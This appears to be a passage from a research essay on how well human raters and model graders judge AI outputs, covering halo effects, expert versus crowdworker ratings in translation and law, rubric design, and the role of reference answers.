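The students also knew which model had written each answer, and a model's reputation can affect people's impressions of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. People who read a flattering description initially rated the model's intelligence higher than those who read an unflattering one (5.46 against 4.79 out of 7). After three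 tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of their finished work did not predict these changes. The study measured general impressions, not judgments of correctness, but a halo effect would carry a general impression into a correctness score.

Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, studied 38 secondary school students who entered the German Physics Olympiad. The students rated how correct GPT-4o's comments on their solutions seemed, from 1 to 5. Two people checked the feedback and found errors in 13 of the 64 cases, although the model had received an expert outline of each solution. Only two students mentioned errors in their written remarks.

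The comparison of ratings used only the most popular problem, so that each student counted once. On average, 27 students rated correct feedback 4.3 and nine rated wrong feedback 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but with nine students in one group, a true gap of as much as one point would also fit the data. The study therefore can't show that students were unable to tell correct feedback from wrong, only that wrong feedback could get high ratings from people with an unusual interest in physics.

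### Would training, time or better instructions help?

Someone could object that these raters were careless, rushed or badly briefed, and that a developer could fix all three. Hosking and colleagues expected precise instructions, worked examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters to partly solve the problem.

Instructions and quality control make raters more consistent. Wang and colleagues raised agreement on correctness from 0.47 to 0.79 by clarifying their guidelines, removing unreliable annotators and discarding about half of all the annotations. But discarding conflicting annotations automatically raises agreement, and raters who share a mistaken impression also agree. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors despite receiving the two most relevant instructions, which were to look facts up and to judge each error separately.

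Wen and colleagues also screened their raters for accuracy and paid them for it. After practice, they kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. A reader earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one. The programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

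Time probably matters. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading task, so ordinary readers could work them out from the passage. More time would also have let the programmers write more tests. In a pilot they averaged 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used about 34 per problem to decide whether a program was correct. Nobody reran the study with longer time limits, so we don't know how far false approvals would fall.

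### Inattention or lack of knowledge

One way to tell the two causes apart is to point the rater to the line with the error. If the rater then recognises the error, they missed it because they didn't have enough time or weren't paying enough attention; otherwise, they lack the knowledge to see it.

By this test, the crowdworkers who missed repeated items or approved of ten cups of coffee a day were inattentive. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a related failure with false statements that the model disputed. Crowdworkers read the model's response while doing another task, choosing search terms, and did not reliably learn from most forms of disagreement that the statement was inaccurate. They needed no outside knowledge to find the warning, since it was in the text.

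A rubric can fix this kind of failure if it directs raters to the right thing to check, as in "Does any item appear twice in the list?" Raters asked "Is the answer accurate?" still have to decide what to check and how hard to try, which may be why the broad question about accuracy helped Wu and Aji's crowdworkers so little.

In the reading and programming tasks, by contrast, raters were already looking for errors and needed more time or more tests. Adding attributes to the form would not have given them either. Raters could also have had less time to find errors, because they would have spent part of the three minutes on clarity and style.

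The effect of lacking knowledge is harder to isolate, because most of these experiments used material that raters could in principle have checked. The physics and circuit studies come closer to isolating it, though the students had at least some training and may have missed some errors through haste. People's own accounts also suggest that knowledge matters. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants reported that they could generally recognise ChatGPT's mistakes, especially on subjects they knew. One said that odd phrasing sometimes made an answer seem wrong. Raters can't use that clue when a model writes false statements as smoothly as true ones.

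The undergraduate with the twelve-page proof would have no such clue that a lemma from an unfamiliar field was false. If the rubric included the question "Is this lemma true?", the student would answer it, but might base the answer mostly on how clear and well organised the rest of the proof was. In that case, a developer reading the form would see a separate score for validity that mostly measured presentation a second time.

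## Is it the split or the expertise that improves judgments?

Developers who want better ratings can change the rating form or the raters. Many do both by giving experts a detailed rubric, which makes it hard to tell how much the rubric contributed. Machine translation researchers have come closest to changing each separately.

Like the twelve-page proof, a translation can read smoothly and still be wrong, and a rater who reads mostly for style may not notice. Translation researchers call the two attributes fluency and accuracy. Accuracy, their version of correctness, means that the translation keeps the meaning of the original.

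### The same scale with different raters

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected three sets of ratings for translated news stories from WMT 2020, a competition for translation systems. They included both human and machine translations and did not tell the raters which were which.

For the first set, crowdworkers scored short segments of text from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar. For the second, six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale. For the third, six other professionals used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted the errors in each segment and gave each a category and a severity. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so lower totals are better.

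The tables give the average scores, with each human translation's rank among the ten sets of translations.

| English to German | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human translation A | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
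| Seven machine systems | 4.85–5.11 | 3.32–3.95 | 2.02–2.99 |

| Chinese to English | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Eight machine systems | 4.83–5.11 | 3.89–4.03 | 5.03–5.85 |

These systems are from 2020, so their scores don't show how well machines translate now, but the differences between the columns are still informative. Crowdworkers ranked a machine system first for Chinese to English and one of the human translations seventh. Professionals using the same simple scale ranked every human translation above every machine system in both language pairs.

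The professionals scored the machine translations into German about 1.3 points lower than the crowdworkers did, but scored German translations A and B only about 0.2 points lower, so they were not just stricter in general. Presumably they saw errors that the crowdworkers had missed. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers only one, but averaging over 1,418 segments leaves little random noise, and noise would not favour machine translations.

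The crowdworkers also undervalued good translations. Linguists had produced the German paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. The crowdworkers ranked it below the output of two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers preferred literal translations because those are easier to check.

### What error marking added

Freitag and colleagues conclude that error marking made the gap between people and machines more visible. The human lead grew in raw numbers. The best machine system for Chinese to English had 39% more error points than human translation B (5.03 against 3.62), while on the simple scale the two were only 0.26 points apart.

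Error points and scale points are different units, so a fairer comparison divides the lead of the lowest-ranked human translation by the distance between the best and worst machine systems. For English to German, this ratio is 0.59 on the simple scale and 0.63 with error marking. For Chinese to English, it is 1.86 on the simple scale and 1.72 with error marking. By this measure, error marking hardly changed the lead, and nearly all of the improvement in the ranking came from replacing the raters.

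The professionals' scores put the systems in nearly the same order under both forms, but the two sets of scores for single segments had a correlation of only about 0.5. That matters for training because a model learns from scores for single outputs. It isn't clear which set was more accurate, because Freitag and colleagues had no standard other than the error marking itself.

Error marking was most useful for showing what was wrong. In Chinese-to-English translation, machine systems had almost as few error points for fluency as human translators (0.59 against 0.54), and accuracy errors made up 72% of the total gap between them. This fits the premise that strong outputs differ mainly in correctness. It may also explain the crowdworkers' scores, since anyone who judged mostly by the English would have seen little difference between the translations.

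Developers still use this kind of record. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) had professionals assess more than a million words of literary translation, before and after language models revised it. Revision improved the overall scores, but the error marks showed reliable gains in fluency and style and smaller, less consistent gains in accuracy. A developer with only the overall scores might have assumed that accuracy had improved just as much. An accuracy column is only informative, though, if the raters can recognise a mistranslation.

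### Crowdworkers with an error list

Freitag and colleagues did not ask crowdworkers to mark errors, but Sai, Dixit and colleagues tried doing so in *IndicMT Eval* (2022), while preparing a dataset of translations from English into Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam.

They began with crowdworkers who were native speakers of these languages. In one pilot, the crowdworkers gave each translation an overall score, but the scores were highly subjective. Showing them reference translations, which had flaws of their own, led them to ignore some errors.

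In another pilot, the crowdworkers used the MQM scheme instead. Their annotations were inconsistent, so Sai and colleagues had three people per language annotate the same segments and discuss their disagreements, hoping they would settle on a common way of marking. They also had a fourth person combine three people's annotations. Neither remedy produced satisfactory agreement.

They then hired language experts with translation experience, who first practised on 50 sentences. On 200 segments per language, the correlation between two experts' scores ranged from 0.52 for Marathi to 0.61 for Malayalam, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

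This is the most direct evidence on non-experts using a detailed form, but it is weak. Sai and colleagues give no agreement figures for the crowdworkers, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also measured consistency rather than accuracy. Still, if the scheme itself had made up for the crowdworkers' lack of skill, the discussions should have helped more than they did.

An older study by Castilho and colleagues, described in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), supports the same conclusion. Crowdworkers and professionals scored fluency and accuracy separately, and across 11 languages the crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores on both than the professionals did. The researchers argued that people without knowledge of translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version better than another.

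In a later study, raters with less specialised training did much better. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) dropped the error categories, which raters need training to apply. Raters highlighted each error, marked it as major or minor, and then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100. Eight bilingual annotators did this in one round and ten translators in another. For comparison, ten professionals with MQM experience applied the full scheme to the same English-to-German translations.

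Kocmi and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of 13 sets of translations with the ranking from an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. The simpler scheme and the full scheme each put 74 of the 78 pairs of sets (94.9%) in the same order as that campaign. Overall scores from another campaign, whose raters had not marked errors first, matched the MQM order less often.

So people don't need training in error categories, at least to rank systems. But unlike the undergraduate with the proof, these raters had relevant expertise. They knew both languages well enough to compare each translation with the original and see whether it was accurate, though they lacked practice with a particular form.

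Kocmi and colleagues also calculated scores from the highlighted errors alone. These ranked the systems less well than the overall scores that the same people gave after highlighting. Similarly, the overall scores from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers tracked errors more closely after the crowdworkers had worked through a list. Marking errors may therefore work better as preparation for an overall judgment than as a replacement for one.

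### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In an experiment with lawyers, Yang and colleagues kept the expertise the same and changed only the form of judgment. They told a language model to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including completeness, precision and nuance. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better (average correlation 0.908) than rubric totals did (0.150).

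Those two figures make the difference between single judgments look larger than it was. In pairwise choices, a lawyer preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, that answer got the higher total 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The correlations pool about 17 judgments per comparison, which magnifies a small advantage. The majority of 17 independent raters would be right about 93% of the time if each rater were right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time.

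The rubrics did badly partly because most criteria did not separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared scores criterion by criterion, about three-quarters were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the excellent answer scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Lawyers choosing between two memos can respond to any difference they notice, including those a rubric would give them no way to record.

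Better rubrics might have done better. Yang and colleagues found that 80% of the 84 items they examined from five of the rubrics matched one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. An answer with better judgment or more nuance would have gained little from such items. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether all rubrics have this weakness or only these.

Length complicates the result further. In the original pairs, the answer intended to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" answers and generated longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

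Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part $L$ that reverses with length and a part $Q$ that does not:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

This gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0, which produces the earlier figure of about 66% for length. That estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%). It assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions differed from the old ones in no other way that mattered. Some of the longer versions may really have been better, since a longer memo can cover more.

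With length balanced, the model estimates that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The comparison is unfair to pairwise choice because longer answers probably also satisfied more rubric criteria, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

More experience did not bring judgments closer to the intended order. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice picked the better answer in 74.3% of pairwise choices, and those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers. They may have paid less attention to length or valued things that the six dimensions left out.

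A detailed rubric can make experts' overall rankings worse, even when other experts wrote it. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers use the rubric to guide a pairwise choice instead of adding up its scores.

### Graders with and without separate criteria

Researchers can compare pairwise choices with rubric scores more cleanly using model graders, because the same model can do both. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them matched the intended order more often when choosing between two answers than when scoring with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the better answer 89.0% of the time in pairs and 46.5% of the time through rubric scores. But a grader that always chose the longer answer would have reached 99.3%, so the 89.0% may partly reflect a preference for length.

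Part of the rubrics' problem was how the scores were added up. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points for meeting criteria, but also penalized them more for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other faults. The "excellent" answers scored higher in total than the "intermediate" ones on 37% of tasks. Without the penalties, they did so on 83%. Removing the penalties made little difference for the human raters.

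*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human scores. In one task, experts judged how well outputs followed instructions by giving each output an overall score and answering yes-or-no questions about each part of the instructions. The models did the same, and the table shows the correlation between their judgments and the experts'.

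| How the model judged | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each in its own prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Splitting the judgment did not raise agreement, and asking all the questions together lowered it a lot. The models then leaned heavily towards answering "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to a bias in which early answers influence later ones, much like the halo effect in people. A developer who wants separate scores from a grader should therefore ask for each one separately.

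On one of three school essay tasks, GPT-4o agreed with people more on most separate attributes than on the overall score, but on the other two it agreed more on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the original rubric asks for a complicated overall decision, and that otherwise it may only add work. Adding three example essays and more context increased GPT-4o's agreement with people on every attribute.

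Even the experts' overall scores correlated only moderately with their own share of "yes" answers, at about 0.53 to 0.55 in the instruction task. The same people judged the same outputs both ways, so at least one method left something out. The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, compared grading methods on four sets of tasks with expert scores. In the simplest method, a model read the whole rubric and gave one score. In another, called criteria decomposition, a second model first broke the rubric into smaller weighted criteria. The researchers measured how far the scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale.

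Dev and colleagues tried decomposition on two tasks, and it gave larger errors for all five models on both. GPT-4.1's error on school essays barely changed, from 13.4% to 13.6%. But when it judged whether other models had complied with harmful requests, its error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. The criteria may have caused the larger errors, since a model wrote them and the researchers tuned the weights on synthetic examples.

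They also tested a more favourable kind of split on 48 specialised biology answers, for which experts had written a list of specific items. Judging each item separately and then adding up the results reduced the error for the three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26.3% to 15.5%), but increased it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues think that smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once. However, on logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, judging items separately increased the error for all five models.

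In a small pilot, three non-experts, research assistants with at most an introductory college course in biology, scored the 48 answers using the experts' rubric. Their average error was 18.7%, compared with about 12% for GPT-4.1, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between individual graders. So non-experts can come fairly close to expert scores on specialised work when experts have listed what to look for. The pilot can't show how much the list helped, because nobody scored the answers without it.

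### When the output is beyond the experts

An expert judging a superhuman output would be in the position of Freitag and colleagues' crowdworkers. Those crowdworkers gave good scores to machine translations with errors that professionals noticed, and they ranked an unusual but good human translation below two machine systems. A specialist checking a proof that uses methods new to the field might similarly approve a false lemma or reject a valid step because it looks strange.

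Adding more experts would help only if each were right more often than not. Pooling 17 judgments raises a success rate of 66.9% to about 93%, but it lowers accuracy when a shared bias makes raters wrong more than half the time. In the comparisons with reversed lengths, lawyers chose the intended better answer 43.7% of the time. If that answer really was better, a majority of 17 such lawyers would choose it only about 30% of the time.

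Expert rubrics have the same limit. The biology list helped research assistants because someone already knew what a good answer should contain. If no mathematician understands the central idea of a proof, nobody can write an equivalent list for it. Mathematicians could still include "every step is valid", but that item is already on the undergraduate's form.

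## Why can weak graders mark hard work with a rubric?

Cheap language models with a rubric can mark difficult exams about as reliably as expensive ones. This is the best evidence against the bottleneck argument, because if no rubric can make up for missing expertise, weak graders should do worse than strong ones on hard questions. But these graders did well mainly because their rubrics contained the right answers.

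### Marking an exam cheaply

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models answer and mark 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects, including chemistry, civics and Chinese. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers. Each rubric consisted of the official answer plus any marking criteria that the exam board had published.

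Lin then ran two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort each. All six versions answered the questions, and each marked every set of answers three times. They also marked a blank sheet and a sheet of the official answers, for a total of 3,456 scores.

Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Some of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the rest comes from differences between graders or from noise. The ICC is the share that comes from the answers:

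$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}$ is the variation due to some graders being more generous than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation, such as one grader's unusually low mark for one answer. An ICC of 1 means it doesn't matter which grader marks an answer, while an ICC near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on the grader or on chance.

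Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own exam score from 79% to 93% of full marks, but it changed the average mark that either model gave by less than one percentage point. Lin also tried stronger graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and they gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

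No human examiner marked these answers, so the study measured how well the graders agreed with one another, and they could have agreed on wrong marks. Lin's only checks on accuracy were the two extra sheets, one blank and one containing the official answers. The graders always gave the blank sheet zero and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, but a grader that has the official answers can mark that second sheet correctly just by matching the texts. Human examiners might have given different marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a language model's marks differed substantially from the human assessments.

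Lin's graders also weren't weak by the standard of this exam, since even the worst of them scored 79% on it. In *FrontierScience*, by contrast, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mark attempts at PhD-level research problems on which it scored only 25% itself, using rubrics written by scientists. They report that model and human judgments did not meaningfully differ when using the rubric, so a grader can mark work that it could not have produced.

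### Marking without the official answer

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the same graders mark twelve of the questions again with less help.

| What the graders had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the scores much less reliable and raised them by about 7 percentage points. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, so this last step applied to only the other nine.

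When graders did not have the official answer, their marking depended on whether they could work out the answer themselves. Lin looked at five questions on which the six models' answers had earned clearly different marks. The gaps between marks stayed as wide as before on a maths question and a civics question, which graders could solve, but shrank to about a third of their former size on questions that graders could check only against the official answer. Reasoning effort also began to affect the marking. Lin concludes that without the rubric, a grader has to answer the question in order to grade it.

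The ICC falls when graders disagree more, but also when they give every answer a similar mark. It was only 0.466 on six other questions, mostly essays, for which the exam board had published no marking criteria. The graders disagreed there about as much as on most other questions, but they gave all six models' answers nearly the same marks. Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

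The finding that criteria add nothing may not apply elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that graders needed both reference answers and descriptions of what each score means to agree well with people. That study used older models, but it also compared graders with people rather than with one another. Lin's graders could agree with one another without criteria and still be stricter or more lenient than a human examiner.

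### Graders who could not have answered

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether graders can judge answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test and corrected the reference answers for those 40. The professionals then helped mark 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect.

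Five of those models graded the same answers, with and without the reference. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. The table shows kappa according to whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

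| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference / reference | Answered wrongly: no reference / reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.65 |

Graders without a reference did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly, but all of them improved a great deal with one. Across all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference agreed with the human verdicts more (0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47), although Qwen was much worse at answering the finance questions itself.

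These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones could answer more of the questions. A reference would then be less necessary for these questions, but graders would still need one for questions that the newer models also get wrong.

A more serious weakness is that the people marking the answers had the references too. They had to mark as if the reference were correct, even if they found an error in it. So some of the agreement in the reference columns may only be due to people and graders following the same text. This doesn't explain why graders without a reference did so much worse on questions they couldn't answer.

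The study also tested five leading reward models, which score answers without a reference. When choosing between a correct answer and an incorrect one, they had kappas from 0.24 to 0.44. Every grader with a reference did better on the same task. A developer who trains with such a reward model may therefore reward many wrong answers, even in a field where experts could supply the right ones.

### People with the official answer

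Reference answers seem to help people in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers, who work in data science, marked GPT-4o's answers using the agency's official answers and the relevant laws. Their verdicts agreed closely (kappa = 0.88).

One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards a storey's floor area. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act, which measures it from the centre lines of the walls. A non-expert might never find that provision, but with the official answer they can see whether GPT-4o applied it.

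Chae and colleagues attribute the agreement to the official answers and laws, which they say made reliable marking possible without specialised legal expertise. But the kappa of 0.88 measures only how closely the two researchers agreed with each other. No lawyer marked the same answers for comparison, and nobody repeated the task without the official answers.

GPT-4o also graded the answers with the official ones as references. It approved 85% of the answers that people judged right and only about 3% of those they judged wrong. If the human verdicts were correct and only 3 in 16 answers were right, about 86% of the answers GPT-4o approved would be right, compared with 51% for the expert in the earlier example about proofs. This shows how much easier marking is when the grader is given the answer.

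Source documents can help graders too. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system that replied that it couldn't determine the cost from its sources. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the sources, the grader pointed out that one of them gave a range starting at $100 to $300 per square foot.

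Kumar and colleagues then measured how well three graders detected claims that the sources didn't support. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Having the sources affected scores far more than the choice of grader did, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

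### When the reference is wrong

Graders that depend on a reference can also repeat its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to contain an error and a wrong final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with the correct human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. References copied from unrelated questions gave a kappa of 0.50, no lower than having no reference, so the damage came from plausible errors.

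Such errors occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues corrected the 40 maths and reasoning questions after finding that 15 of the original references, all written by GPT-4, had wrong answers or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

Some graders ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 models to mark answers against them. In one question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. The grader should then pass an answer naming Lehmann and fail one naming Buffon, whatever it learned in training.

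On science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the original reference answers 98.5% of the time. When Lee and colleagues replaced those references with random answers from other questions, the figure fell to 49.8%, about what guessing would produce. With more plausible replacements, it fell only to 77.1%. Stronger instructions to follow the reference helped only partly, and when GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its verdicts followed the random replacements even less often.

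Ignoring a false reference would have produced the right mark in these cases, but a grader that rejects false references because they conflict with its training may also reject true ones for the same reason. This would matter most for new discoveries, which are likely to conflict with earlier beliefs.

GPT-5 followed the replacements much more faithfully, losing less than 3 percentage points on every set of questions. A newer grader may therefore be better at applying an expert's surprising but correct answer. It would apply an expert's mistake just as faithfully, so developers still need to check the references.

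A model can also write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also used answers that GPT-4o had written and people had judged correct. The graders' kappa was 0.61 with these references, not far below the 0.69 with human ones. Model-written references would save experts some work, but someone would still have to verify them.

### Carrying the answer or naming an attribute

The rubrics that helped weak graders contained the answer. The five-entry form for the twelve-page proof only names attributes, such as clarity and validity.

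One of the finance questions asks how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and the correct expense for the year is $7,875. A rubric could include the item "gives an expense of $7,875". This is a *presence criterion*, which an output meets by containing something specified. The rubric could instead ask whether the answer "calculates the expense correctly". This is a *truth criterion*, which an output meets only if what it says is true, and the judge has to establish that independently. A judge who doesn't know the accounting rule can look for the number but can't tell whether the calculation is correct.

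Once an expert has worked out the answer, they can turn a truth criterion into a presence criterion, which other people and models can apply as often as they like. This helps developers, who may need to mark thousands of answers to the same question. But the rubric contains only knowledge that its author already had.

References are also less useful when a task has many good answers. A good summary, unlike a correct numerical answer, can differ from the reference in almost every sentence. Kumar and colleagues gave graders a correct reference summary of a news article instead of the article itself, and the graders did no better than with no reference (0.552 against 0.565). Giving graders both the summary and the article removed most of the gain in precision that the article alone had provided. Expert-written rubrics had a similar problem in Yang and colleagues' experiment with lawyers, where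 most criteria did not distinguish between the answers.

Proofs have this problem too. Suppose the undergraduate receives a known, valid proof of the same theorem. If the model's proof follows the same steps, the undergraduate can look for differences between the two. If it uses a different argument, the known proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the model's twelve pages prove it.

A superhuman output may have no reference answer, or only one that is worse than the output. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to mark answers wrong when they gave more specific details than a short official answer. An expert's rubric could similarly penalise a superhuman output for including something the expert didn't know.

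### Could an author supply part of the answer?

A defender of rubrics could reply that a rubric's writer doesn't need a complete answer. The writer may know some results that a solution should reach along the way, or some property that any right answer must have. A non-expert could then check for those, even if nobody could confirm the whole solution.

Wang and colleagues' *FrontierScience* rubrics show that marking intermediate results can work. Each rubric divides 10 points among separate items, some of which reward steps in the reasoning, such as writing down a particular equation. But the scientists who wrote the problems had also written full solutions, so they knew which intermediate steps to list, and at least two other experts reviewed each problem.

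Under these rubrics, a score of 7 out of 10 also counts as a success. That may be reasonable for measuring how much of a research problem a model can solve, but a proof with one invalid step could pass. A correct solution could lose points if it doesn't use the equation in the rubric.

Even when nobody has solved a problem, the rubric's author may know something about the solution. For example, if mathematicians have already proved the theorem in two dimensions, the new proof should give the same result there. The undergraduate could check this if someone explained how. But the author can write such rubric items only for the parts of the proof that overlap with existing knowledge, and the errors may be in the new parts, like the doubtful lemmas in the coin-flip solution.

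Graders can use properties that any right answer must have to help rule out wrong ones. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) proposes judging research-level mathematics by a solution's consequences when there is no answer key. The First Proof referees doubted one of the coin-flip lemmas for this kind of reason, but they could do so only because they knew the field.

Passing such a check is weaker evidence than matching a known answer. *UQ* (2025), a test made up of unsolved questions, uses language models mainly to rule out false answers, without trying to prove any answer right. It warns that these checks are often wrong but can still help human reviewers. A check that caught half of the wrong proofs the undergraduate would otherwise approve would help with the twelve-page proof, but would not settle whether it was right. If only 3 in 16 proofs were right, the check would raise the chance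 that an approved proof was right from 23% to 37%.

To measure how many wrong answers a check catches, a developer needs some questions with known answers. *UQ* therefore tested its checks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions with an answer key. The checks may perform differently on unsolved questions, but a developer can't measure the difference without an answer key.

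## Which attributes can a non-expert check?

Even if the undergraduate's verdict on validity is little better than a guess, it helps the developer to know which verdicts are guesses, and an overall judgment doesn't show this.

Suppose the undergraduate gives two proofs 7 out of 10 each. In the first, they found a reference to a paper that does not exist but liked everything else. In the second, they found no faults but felt uneasy about an argument they couldn't follow. The developer should probably query the first proof and show the second to a specialist, but can't tell that from two identical 7s. On the five-entry form, the first proof would have a low score for citations, which an undergraduate can check, and the second a middling score for validity, which they mostly can't. Validity carries 50 of the 100 points under the weights used earlier, so half of the total could be guesswork,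 and separate scores show the developer which half.

The developer can then act on the trustworthy scores, ignore the others and have specialists check only the lemmas. This works even if the undergraduate gets no better at judging validity, but the developer needs to know which attributes are *checkable* for this rater, meaning that the rater's judgments of them tend to match the correct answers where those are known.

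### What a check requires

A developer can make a first guess at which attributes a non-expert can check by asking what a rater would have to do to check each one. The table sorts some questions about the proof this way, along with questions about a business pitch discussed in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026). A language model wrote the pitch for a company offering after-school tutoring in China.

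| What the check requires | Twelve-page proof | Business pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | Does it define every symbol? | Does it include a revenue forecast? |
| Looking something up | Do the cited papers exist? | Is the business legal? |
| Running or recalculating something | Does the formula hold for small numbers? | Do the revenue figures add up? |
| Knowledge the rater lacks | Is the central lemma true? | Is the growth forecast realistic? |

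China had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021, and the pitch's revenue figures did not add up. A non-expert could have found the ban online and caught the wrong totals with a calculator. Yet two language models acting as graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, gave the pitch 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 and praised its formatting and professional tone.

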